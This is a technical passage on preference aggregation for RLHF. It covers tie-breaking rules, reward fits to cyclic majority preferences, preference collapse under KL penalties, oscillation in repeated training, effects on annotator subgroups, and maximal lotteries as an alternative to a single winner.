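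Coin-flipped labels can even be useful. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a preferred response, change a feature that should not matter, and add the original and altered versions to the training data as a tie, with each equally likely to be labelled the winner. Because these labels don't favour the feature, training on them reduces the model's reliance on it. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both versions the same reward, and its effect grows with the gap between their rewards. Moya and colleagues therefore pick the ties with the largest gaps, and they got a comparable reduction with fewer ties than random selection needed.

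Breaking a single tied pair can also create or remove a cycle. In a footnote, Xiao and colleagues allow ties to be resolved arbitrarily, which is convenient for their proofs but can change the reward. Suppose five of the 25 annotators who rank C, A, B swap their first two choices. A still beats B with 70% and B still beats C with 60%, but A and C now tie at 50–50. If the tie is resolved in favor of A, majority labels give the order A, B, C. If it is resolved in favor of C, they form a cycle, all three rewards are equal, and the reward no longer reflects the 70% majority for A over B. Counting the tie as half a win for each gives A 1.5 wins, B 1 and C 0.5, so the reward still ranks A above B and B above C.

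### Breaking a tie between aggregate scores

In the original example, every label is decisive, and the tie appears only when the developer counts wins. The developer can use the same rules to break this tie.

| Rule | Winner for the 100 annotators | Bias in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | A, if the order is alphabetical | Towards whatever produces the first response in the list |
| Coin flip | Each with probability 1/3 | None on average, but B wins as often as A |
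| Designated annotator | A, B or C, depending on the person | Towards one person's taste on every tied prompt |
| Borda count | A | Towards responses that benefit from clones |
| Length | The longest response | Towards long answers |
| Leave the rewards equal | None | Towards the starting model's habits |

A designated annotator has no more influence than anyone else when the votes produce a winner, but decides every tied prompt alone. If the developer picks that person at random, each response's chance of winning equals its share of first-place rankings: 45% for A, 30% for B and 25% for C. Picking a new person for each prompt spreads this influence among annotators.

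The Borda count is the most defensible tie-break in the table for this example, because it uses information in the votes that the majority labels discarded. It cannot break the tie in the classic paradox, where all three responses have the same Borda count. Neither can any other measure that uses only the votes and treats all annotators equally and all responses equally. Xia proves that there is always a tie-breaking rule that is unfair only in cases like this, where every tie-break would be unfair.

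A reward model cannot distinguish an order produced by a tie-break from a real preference. If the developer converts the order into rewards with equal gaps of 1, the reward predicts that 73% of people prefer the winner to the runner-up, even if a coin flip broke the tie.

Finer scores make exact ties rarer. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging research ideas, found that language models limited to whole-number ratings often gave tied scores in more than 40–60% of comparisons, while its own continuous reward models tied in about 1% or less. But a continuous score can also differ slightly between two equally good responses solely because of randomness in training.

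### Equal rewards leave the choice to the starting model

If every response has the same reward, every policy earns the same expected reward, so only the KL penalty affects which policy is best. The penalty is smallest when the policy equals the reference policy, so training changes nothing. Suppose the reference policy produces A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%. After training on the tied rewards of the 100 annotators, the best policy still produces the three responses at those rates. If the developer then always takes the most likely response, every user gets C.

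The same holds for a tie among only some of the responses. The policy that maximises the usual objective is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. When two responses have equal rewards, the exponential factors cancel in their ratio, so π(y)/π(y') = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y'). Suppose the reference policy gives A 10%, B 10%, C 30% and a poor fourth response 50%. Strong optimisation removes the fourth response and leaves A, B and C at 20%, 20% and 60%.

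Leaving rewards equal therefore reflects the votes accurately but favours whatever the starting model already tended to write. This can be reasonable if that model is varied and well behaved, but it is a poor choice if the developer collected the feedback to change the model's habits.

### One random annotator for each pair

The usual practice of collecting one label per pair also breaks ties at random. If a different random annotator labels each pair in the running example, A beats both B and C with probability 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.315 and comes first. B comes first with probability 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, and C with probability 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22. In the remaining 28.5% of cases, the three labels form a cycle.

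| Who decides each pair | A first | B first | C first | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different random annotator for each pair | 31.5% | 18.0% | 22.0% | 28.5% |
| The majority of three random annotators for each pair | 33.3% | 14.0% | 20.2% | 32.4% |
| One random annotator for all three pairs | 45.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| The majority of all 100 annotators | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

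With majority labels, more votes per pair make a cycle more likely, because the population's majority preferences form a cycle. Having one person label all three pairs avoids cycles, but the labels then reflect only that person's ranking.

The effect of the draw depends on when it takes place. If it happens once, during labelling, the result becomes a permanent part of the training data, and under strong optimisation everyone who asks this question gets the same answer. There is an 18% chance that this answer is B, although 70% of annotators prefer A to B, and nothing in the finished reward indicates that the answer was chosen by chance. Across many prompts with the same pattern of votes, A, B and C would each win some, but a user who asks the same question twice would still get the winner of the original draw both times.

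A system could instead make a fresh draw for every answer. If it picked each response with equal probability whenever a draw was cyclic, users would get A 41% of the time, B 27.5% and C 31.5%. This is one kind of lottery over responses. It keeps one unlucky label from permanently overriding anyone's preferences, but some users get B even though most annotators would have given them A.

With enough independent labels per pair, averaging them recovers the sizes of the majorities, and an ordinary fit returns to the Borda order A, C, B. Averaging the rewards from many separate fits produces the same order, and neither kind of averaging recovers the cycle. Each separate fit uses one label for each of the three pairs and a penalty on squared rewards. It gives a response a positive reward a for two wins, 0 for one win and −a for no wins. The expected numbers of wins for A, B and C are 1.15, 0.90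 and 0.95, so their average rewards are 0.15a, −0.10a and −0.05a.

### Reward models with a third outcome

The Bradley–Terry model has no probability for a tie, but two extensions, from 1967 and 1970, add one. In both, the reward gap is still d = r(y) − r(z).

The Rao–Kupper model assumes that people cannot detect small differences. It sets a threshold α, with

P(y ≻ z) = σ(d − α) and P(z ≻ y) = σ(−d − α),

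and gives the remaining probability to a tie. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. With strengths λ = e^r and a parameter ν,

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_y λ_z) / (λ_y + λ_z + 2ν√(λ_y λ_z)).

In both models, ties are most likely when the rewards are equal, and setting α or ν to zero gives Bradley–Terry again. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that decisive verdicts still follow the logistic formula under Davidson but not under Rao–Kupper. For the short and long answers, Davidson gives a gap of 0.59, the same as dropping the ties, and Rao–Kupper gives 0.45. But when there are many pairs, they all share one α or ν, so a pair with unusually many ties gets a smaller gap.

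Liu, Ge and Zhu use the Rao–Kupper model to calculate how breaking ties by coin flip distorts a Bradley–Terry reward. With θ = e^α, they prove that every reward gap shrinks, by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)). At θ = 5, where equally good responses tie two thirds of the time, a true gap of 1 becomes about 0.58 and a true gap of 4 becomes about 3.1. The order of the rewards stays the same, but small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones, so changing τ cannot undo the distortion. This counts as an error only if the true reward is the one in the Rao–Kupper model, so it is not a problem for a developer who wants to predict forced choices.

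*Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for generated video this way, with θ = 5. Its stated reason is that plain Bradley–Terry models often assign large reward gaps to tied pairs.

Neither extension helps with a cycle. None of the 100 annotators reports a tie, so the best-fitting α and ν are zero and the rewards don't change. A single reward may also treat responses as equal both when nobody can tell them apart and when people's preferences among them form a cycle, although the two cases are quite different.

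### Testing how reward models score equally good answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models handle the first kind of tie. Its Ties section has 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The leading models of mid-2025 scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on this section, and the model with the best overall benchmark result scored 81.

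A high score does not guarantee that the trained policy will vary its answers. Suppose "red" has a reward 0.5 higher than "green", and every wrong answer is at least 2 lower than both. The reward model passes on this prompt. But Malik and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.05 in their own training runs, and at that setting the optimal policy multiplies the odds of "red" over "green" by e^10, about 22,000. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the benchmark would be more informative if it compared the spread among correct answers with τ.

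### Experiments that change the tie rule

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of handling ties in translation and summarisation. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and treats τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They then trained on the clear pairs alone, on all pairs with the higher-scoring translation in each tie counted as the winner, and on all pairs with ties handled by the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model.

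Forcing a winner in tied pairs made the results worse at almost every distance from the reference policy. Modelling the ties worked as well as dropping them, with a smaller KL divergence. The summarisation results followed the same pattern.

The DPO model trained only on clear pairs gave very different rewards to translations of nearly equal quality. On new translation pairs that were tied by construction, its reward gaps had a standard deviation of 13.2 at τ = 0.1, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version. Dropping ties is nonetheless common, and Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Llama 3, who discarded pairs of similar responses.

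Liu, Ge and Zhu found too few human datasets with ties, so they used two language models to label ties in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labeled 847 as ties and the other 3,553. A policy trained with the Rao–Kupper model beat one trained with ordinary DPO more often as the share of tied pairs in the training set rose. This is weak evidence about what people would prefer, because AI judges both labeled the ties and decided which policy won.

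Results from other fields are less favourable to the special models. *RENEW* (2026), which learns to predict simple puzzle environments from preferences, compared dropping ties with labelling them 0.5 and found small, inconsistent differences. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that the Davidson model fitted its data worse than dropping ties or counting each tie as either half a win or a full win for both sides. All four studies concern ties within a pair, and none compares ways of choosing among responses in a cycle.

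## What policy training does with a reward fitted to cyclic preferences

When the 100 annotators judge all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards of A, B and C are about 0.20, −0.13 and −0.07. The gaps are small, but training can still make the policy choose A almost every time, even though 55% of the annotators prefer C to A.

### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

Written out, the usual training objective is

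J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The formula for the best policy, already used for tied rewards, takes three steps to derive.

1. Define π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = τ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.
2. Put this expression for r(y) into J. The terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves J(π) = τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*).
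3. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π* is the only optimum.

For any two responses, the ratio of their probabilities is therefore their ratio under the reference policy times e^((r(y) − r(y'))/τ). Dividing τ by ten raises the exponential factor to the tenth power. If the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, the optimal policies are:

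| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 29% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

At τ = 1, the odds of A against C are 1.3 to 1, the same as the reward model predicts for a vote between them. At τ = 0.1, they are about 15 to 1.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, for two responses, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/τ), where p is the share of people who prefer y. They report that developers typically choose a τ between 0.01 and 0.1. At τ = 0.1, an 80–20 split in preferences becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. A 51–49 split becomes 60–40 at τ = 0.1 and 98–2 at τ = 0.01. Real training may stop short of these optimal values.

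### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. They focus on the reference policy as a cause. Even at τ = 1, the trained policy reproduces the reward model's odds only if the reference policy gives the responses equal probability, and language models rarely do. When the researchers sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the language model often gave one response a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's predictions were more even. Length may explain part of this, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so tends to shrink as the response gets longer.

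Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B with DPO on the HH-RLHF dataset and asked it for short stories about a doctor and a close relative. The stories were well written, but they often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. This is evidence that preference training narrows a model's output, though neither experiment tested cyclic preferences.

The policy can collapse to one response even when the preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier variation where ten annotators change their ranking and A becomes the Condorcet winner, the fitted rewards are about 0.34, −0.14 and −0.20. At τ = 0.1 the policy produces A 99% of the time, compared with 91% with the cycle. Liu and colleagues say more generally that a fully optimised policy tends to collapse to one response whether or not there is a Condorcet winner. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized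 Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the collapse is the correct solution of the training objective, so a better optimiser would not prevent it.

When preferences form a cycle, a majority prefers some other response to whichever one the policy collapses to. Without the cycle, a policy that collapsed to A would at least produce the Condorcet winner.

### Regularisers that keep more variety

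Several proposals change the penalty or the reward so that the optimal policy is less concentrated. Xiao, Li and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy is. The optimal policy then gives each response y a probability proportional to e^(r(y)), so its odds match the reward model's exactly.

In its pure form this also removes the pull towards fluent text. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B, a measure of how improbable its own output is, rose to over 2,300, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. The working version applies the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. Much of the mismatch between the policy's odds and the reward model's remained, with the average divergence falling from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

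Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight α and a term with weight β that keeps the output probable under the reference policy. The optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α). Setting α = β gives the usual objective, and α = 1 gives the reward model's odds, weighted by the reference policy. They got the best results between these settings, because quality fell when α was large. They suggest that label noise may be one reason, since amplifying the majority helps when a minority vote is a mistake.

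GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, MARA, raises it for good responses that the reference policy rarely produces, so that all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. The next table shows the proposals applied to the 100 annotators, with a reference policy that produces A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%.

| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, τ = 0.1 | 81% | 3% | 17% |
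| Entropy bonus only | 40% | 29% | 31% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| MARA, if all three count as good | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The first three of these policies inherit the reward model's errors. With the entropy bonus, the policy still favours A over C by 1.3 to 1, although most annotators prefer C, because the bonus matches the policy to the reward rather than the votes. MARA gives each of the three responses an equal share of the probability, regardless of the votes among them. A regulariser can make a policy less certain about the order of the responses, but it cannot recover a majority preference that the reward does not reflect.

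### A loop in repeated training

Developers often train in rounds. The latest policy writes new responses, annotators compare them, and a reward fitted to those comparisons trains the next policy. Since the fitted reward depends on which responses annotators see, the response with the highest reward can change each round. If the policy mostly produces A, the comparisons favour C. If it mostly produces C, they favour B, and if it mostly produces B, they favour A.

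The next table shows this calculation for the 100 annotators. Each round draws its pairs from the latest policy, fits a new reward to those comparisons alone, and trains the policy on that reward at τ = 0.1. The reference policy gives the three responses equal probability in every round. The first round compares all pairs equally often.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 3% | 6% |
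| 2 | 17% | under 1% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 81% | 16% |
| 4 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 5 | 12% | under 1% | 88% |
| 6 | 1% | 90% | 9% |

The annotators' preferences stayed the same between rounds. A developer who stops after round 3 releases B, even though 70% of the annotators prefer A to B.

At τ = 1 the same procedure settles at about 39% A, 28% B and 33% C. At τ = 0.1 it settles at 61% A, 3% B and 36% C if half of the responses in each round's comparisons come from the original even mix. The stronger penalty and the older data both stop the loop, but they lead to very different policies.

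Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, derive conditions of this kind for repeated IPO, in which a response's reward is its win rate against the comparison distribution. They use two dials. The first, λ, is the share of compared responses that come from the latest policy. The second, α, sets how closely the reference policy follows the latest policy, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (replaced every round). Suppose each majority in a cycle of three is 1/2 + a, and that the fixed reference policy and the older data both give the responses equal probability. A policy that starts near equal thirds then keeps oscillating if

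α² + (aλ/τ)² / 3 > 1.

For the classic paradox, a is 1/6. With a fixed reference policy and only fresh responses, the policy oscillates when τ is below about 0.096, which includes nearly all of the values usually used. Taking half of the responses from older data lowers the threshold to 0.048. A reference policy that closely follows the latest one (α = 0.9) raises it to 0.22, and replacing the reference every round makes the policy oscillate at any τ. These thresholds do not apply directly to a Bradley–Terry reward, because its gaps are about four times as large as the gaps in win rate when votes are nearly even.

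They also prove a sufficient condition for convergence that applies to any set of preferences. For the 100 annotators, with a fixed reference and only fresh responses, it guarantees that repeated IPO converges whenever τ is above about 0.115.

Step size has a similar effect. If each round moves the policy only part of the way to its new optimum, the policy concentrates less before the comparisons change. Without a fixed anchor, small steps are not enough to make the latest policy converge. In online IPO, according to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the latest policy circles the equilibrium, although the average over all rounds converges. A steady pull towards the reference policy, together with a limit on step size, makes the latest policy converge too.

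Another option is to fit each reward to the data from all rounds so far. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes this design as a way to reduce overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward. Pooling the data should also slow the loop, because each new round makes up a smaller share of the comparisons.

### Experiments on the loop

In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) observed the loop in a small simulation with three responses in a cycle, with majorities of 90%, 90% and 80%. Repeated DPO jumped between policies that almost always gave a single response, because each round's data favoured whatever beat the previous winner. Repeated IPO also cycled. A variant with a constant penalty for moving away from the reference policy converged.

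They then trained Qwen2-1.5B for many rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback, with an AI model as the judge. Repeated IPO improved quickly during its first pass through the prompts, then fell behind the other methods while its answers grew much longer. This shows instability, but they did not report the model returning to earlier behaviour, as it would in a loop.

Chen, He and colleagues ran simulations on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This gave 118 cyclic sets of four responses. Oscillations were common and grew stronger when the reference followed the policy more closely, the penalty was weaker, or the share of fresh responses was higher. The cycles came partly from switching between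 qualities, and the researchers did not train a language model.

Without a cycle, the same feedback instead makes the policy too concentrated. Chen, He and colleagues prove that when preferences follow a sufficiently regular order, replacing the reference every round drives the policy towards giving only the top response. A fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still become highly concentrated.

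An oscillating policy is a reason to look for a preference cycle, but doesn't prove there is one. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes another cause in repeated DPO. If each round's policy becomes the reference for the next, errors from noisy labels pass into the next objective and can grow, which makes performance swing up and down. Counting the votes within a fixed set of responses can distinguish between the two causes.

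### Who loses

The 55 annotators in the majority that the reward overrides fare differently, because A is the second choice of 25 and the last choice of the other 30. The next table compares the policy at τ = 0.1 with a starting model that produces all three responses equally often. It gives the chance that a member of each group prefers the trained model's response, counting identical responses as half.

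| Ranking | Annotators | Prefer the trained model's response |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 78% |
| A, C, B | 15 | 79% |
| C, A, B | 25 | 51% |
| B, C, A | 30 | 21% |
| All | 100 | 54% |

Training makes the results much better for 45 people and much worse for 30, although the overall win rate of 54% looks like a modest improvement for everyone. Strong optimisation can harm a minority in this way even without a cycle. Xiao and colleagues propose group preference matching, a fairness requirement across subgroups, and prove that standard RLHF does not meet it.

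The loss can also affect the population as a whole. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang define distortion as the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any policy could achieve and the average utility the trained policy achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model, where a parameter s sets how reliably people choose the response that is more useful to them.

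Some loss is unavoidable, since any method can lose a factor of about 2.5 in the worst case when s = 5 and each person makes one comparison. For large s, RLHF's worst-case loss is at least about twice the unavoidable loss, even with no limit on how far the policy may move from the reference. If a limit on the KL divergence binds, RLHF's worst-case loss can grow exponentially with s. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, s no longer bounds RLHF's worst-case loss. These worst cases do not measure how much utility a typical model loses.

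The harm depends on the kind of prompt. As with majority labels, favouring the majority is easiest to defend on matters of fact. Slocum and colleagues give a contrasting example about the best way to reduce income inequality, where four answers have 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. Raising these shares to the tenth power, as τ = 0.1 does, gives the first answer more than 99.99% of the total. People who ask a contested question of values then see one position almost every time, with no sign that 45% of people disagreed.

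### Checks to run before and after training

A developer can start by listing the pairs on which the reward contradicts the majority. This requires several votes per pair, preferably ones not used to fit the reward. Pairs where the trained policy strongly favours the option the majority rejected should come first. For the 100 annotators, the overridden 55% majority for C over A matters more after training than the overridden 60% majority for B over C, because B and C together make up only 9% of the output at τ = 0.1. A fitted reward can also contradict majorities that contain no cycle, so the developer should count cyclic triples before attributing the contradictions to one.

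A developer can easily test for sensitivity to clones by adding paraphrases of one response, giving them the same votes as the original, and refitting the reward. In Procaccia and colleagues' Paris test, adding clones changed which type of description scored highest. Policy training magnifies such changes. Adding two copies of C puts B ahead of A by only 0.04 in reward, but at τ = 0.01, a policy that starts out equally likely to produce each response ends up producing B 98% of the time. Without the copies, it would almost always produce A.

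Win rates against a single opponent can hide a cycle, so the evaluation should use several. The trained policy wins 54% of the time against the even starting model and 68% against a model that always gives B. Against a model that always gives C, it wins only 46%, down from 52% before training. *COMAL* shows that the choice of opponent matters for real models too. INPO with strong regularisation had the highest win rate against the starting model, 77% compared with 75% for COMAL, but COMAL's model won 55% of the time when the two were compared directly. The four repeated-training methods in that comparison formed no cycle, so a ranking that changes with the opponent does not by itself prove that there is a cycle.

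If the pipeline breaks ties at random, the developer should rerun it with different tie-breaking seeds and keep everything else fixed. With majority labels and a random choice among A, B and C, five runs would all produce the same winner with probability 1/81. If the winner changes, the votes did not determine it. Repeating the training with the same tie-breaks but a different training seed shows how much of the variation comes from something other than the tie-breaks.

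Finally, the developer should report win rates for each group of annotators, as well as the average. This requires recording who made each judgment. The developer should choose the groups before looking at the results, since some group will always do badly by chance. In the running example, the breakdown would show that the 54% average includes 30 people who prefer the trained model's response only 21% of the time.

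## Choosing a probability distribution over responses instead of one winner

When majority preferences among responses A, B and C form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner, so a majority always prefers another response to the one a developer picks. But a policy can vary its responses, and if it mixes A, B and C in the right proportions, no other policy beats it on average.

### A game between two policies

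In a two-player game, each player chooses a response to the same prompt. The first player's payoff is the majority margin of their response over the second player's, and the second player's payoff is the negative of that margin. In the running example, the payoff is 0.40 for choosing A against B and -0.20 for choosing C against B. Players may also choose at random, with any probabilities.

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution p over responses that at least breaks even in this game against every distribution q:

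Σ p(y) q(z) M(y, z) ≥ 0,

where M(y, z) is the majority margin of y over z and the sum runs over all pairs. Halpern and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras with introducing the idea, in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn with developing it systematically in 1984. Machine-learning researchers later rediscovered it as the "von Neumann winner".

The lottery is the safest strategy in the game because it maximises the average payoff against the most damaging opponent. Both players have the same choices and one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a built-in advantage. John von Neumann's minimax theorem therefore guarantees that at least one such lottery exists and that it never loses on average. For a fixed set of responses, a linear program can find one quickly.

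### Solving the running example by hand

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. A mixed opponent's result is an average of the results for single responses, so it is enough to check three opponents:

- Against A, the expected margin is −0.40b + 0.10c.
- Against B, it is 0.40a − 0.20c.
- Against C, it is −0.10a + 0.20b.

None of these may be negative. The condition for A gives c ≥ 4b, the one for C gives 4b ≥ 2a, and the one for B gives 2a ≥ c. Together they give c ≥ 4b ≥ 2a ≥ c, so c, 4b and 2a must be equal. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the only solution is 2/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 4/7 for C.

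The lottery picks C 57% of the time and A only 29%. This seems strange at first, because C has the fewest first-place rankings and the narrowest victory, and every earlier rule that produced a single winner from these votes chose A.

In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C's share comes from A's margin over B (0.40), A's from B's margin over C (0.20), and B's from C's margin over A (0.10). An opponent who always chooses A beats B by 0.40 and loses to C by 0.10, so the lottery needs four times as much C as B to break even. C's share grows with A's margin over B because a larger margin makes A a stronger opponent, and only C beats A.

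Extra support can therefore hurt a response. Consider a second group of 100 annotators, in which 40 rank A, B, C; 25 rank C, A, B; 20 rank B, C, A; 10 rank C, B, A; and 5 rank A, C, B. Again 70% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A, so the lottery is the same. Now let the ten people who rank C, B, A move A above B. A's share against B rises to 80% and the other two shares stay the same, but A's probability falls from 2/7 to 2/9, while C's rises from 4/7 to 6/9. This violates monotonicity, the requirement that moving a response up in someone's ranking must not lower its probability. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, list monotonicity among the properties that maximal lotteries lack.

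### When the lottery mixes

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it with certainty. An opponent who always chooses the Condorcet winner ties against that response and beats every other, so any lottery that sometimes picks another response loses to this opponent on average.

If there is no Condorcet winner and no two responses tie, the lottery must mix at least three responses. Any single response loses to some other response. In a mix of two, one beats the other, so an opponent who always chooses the stronger one beats the mix on average. Liu and colleagues prove this and its converse, and show that when the only responses are three in a cycle, each gets some probability. A cycle alone is not enough to make the lottery mix. In the earlier four-response table, y₄ beats all three members of a cycle, so the lottery always picks y₄.

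The lottery also selects only from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. If it sometimes selected an outsider, an opponent could beat it on average by playing the maximal lottery for the Smith set alone, which at least ties against the insiders and beats the outsiders. The lottery may still leave out some members of the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in one long cycle, where the lottery selects three of them with probability one third each and never selects the fourth.

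Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the probabilities of the other responses. If we add a copy of C with the same votes, the two copies share C's 4/7 and A and B keep their probabilities, because each response's expected result against the distribution depends only on the copies' combined probability. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, two extra copies of C were enough to put B first.

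### Do the sizes of the payoffs matter?

A developer could use a different function Ψ of the preference probability as the payoff. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out which functions preserve these properties when no pair ties. The game is guaranteed to pick a Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ gives every majority win at least as high a payoff as a tie and every loss a lower payoff than a tie. This condition does not require Ψ to be increasing.

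To guarantee that the solution stays inside the Smith set (Smith consistency), a continuous payoff must also treat wins and losses symmetrically:

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2).

The log-odds satisfy this condition, but a payoff of t² does not. With log-odds as payoffs, the probabilities in the running example are 28%, 14% and 58%, almost the same as before. If the payoff depends only on which response wins, and not on the margin, each of the three responses gets a probability of one third.

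This robustness is useful because developers must estimate preference probabilities with a model. If the model correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in every pair, and predicts 50% for identical responses, the game will still pick a Condorcet winner when one exists, even if the predicted margins are wrong. Smith consistency also requires the model's predictions for "y over z" and "z over y" to sum to 1. An AI judge with position bias may violate this requirement, but averaging its verdicts over both orders fixes the problem. When there is a cycle, errors in the predicted margins still change the probabilities assigned to the responses in it.

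### Training a language model towards the lottery

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a policy towards the equilibrium of a game whose payoff is the preference probability. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery if an annotator who sees no difference between two responses counts as half a vote for each. The result also holds when annotators must choose, if indifferent annotators choose at random or the developer randomises the order of the responses.

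In 2020, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. This does not conflict with Arrow's original theorem, which concerns rules that return an ordering.

The experiments used copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and a single prompt asking for a favourite colour out of red, green and blue. Each dataset had 2,048 simulated comparisons. One policy learned from a Bradley–Terry reward, and the other learned through a self-play method that aims at the maximal lottery.

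| Simulated preferences | Policy trained on a reward | Policy trained towards the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| The same people without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Three rankings in a cycle, equally common | Always green | About a third each |

The results match the theory. In the cycle, all three Borda scores are equal, so the reward-trained policy's choice of green came from randomness in training. But the test is easy, with one prompt and one-word answers. A method that simply spread its probability evenly whenever no response was best would also give each answer a third. A cycle with unequal margins, such as the one among the 100 annotators, would have been a better test.

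### How much average utility can a method lose?

The lottery's guarantee is about votes, which do not measure how much people care. Gölz and colleagues also bound the lottery's distortion, the worst-case factor by which average utility falls short of the best achievable. In their model, a person prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where u is the person's utility, from 0 to 1, and η is the sharpness of choice (written s in the discussion of policy training).

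For large η and no KL penalty, the main results are:

- Reward-based training has a distortion of at least about η and at most of order η².
- The maximal lottery has a distortion of about η/2.
- No method can guarantee better than about η/2 if each person makes only one comparison.

In the proof for the lottery, let U be average utility and let c = σ(η) − 1/2, which is close to 1/2 when η is large.

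1. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and flattens on both sides. This gives an upper limit on any win rate: P(y ≻ z) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4)U(y) − c·U(z).
2. The lottery at least breaks even against every policy, including the policy π* with the highest average utility. So P(lottery ≻ π*) − 1/2 is at least zero.
3. Combining the two gives 0 ≤ (η/4)U(lottery) − c·U(π*), so the ratio U(π*)/U(lottery) is at most η/(4c). This is about η/2 for large η.

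At η = 5 the limit is 2.53. The corresponding proof for Borda, the rule that reward-based training follows, uses the first step twice. The Borda winner may not beat the best response directly, so the proof compares each of them with the average opponent. This squares the limit, giving 6.4 at η = 5.

Gölz and colleagues show that every method can lose this much by constructing a population whose votes are uninformative. Suppose η = 5 and 2.5% of people get utility 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary response and nothing from the special one. The few strong preferences cancel the many weak ones, so the votes on every pair split almost exactly 50–50. The special response has about two and a half times the average utility of any other, but no method can find it from the votes, and a guess will rarely pick it if there are many responses.

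The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more reliable. When annotators choose noisily, those with strong preferences vote more consistently than those with weak ones, so the vote shares carry some information about preference strength. Very reliable annotators vote the same way whether their preferences are weak or strong, so their vote shares carry little of this information.

The lottery keeps its guarantee under a limit on KL divergence from the reference policy if we compare it with the best policy within the same limit. The second step of the proof still works because the limit also applies to the opponents in the game. Reward-based training does not have this guarantee.

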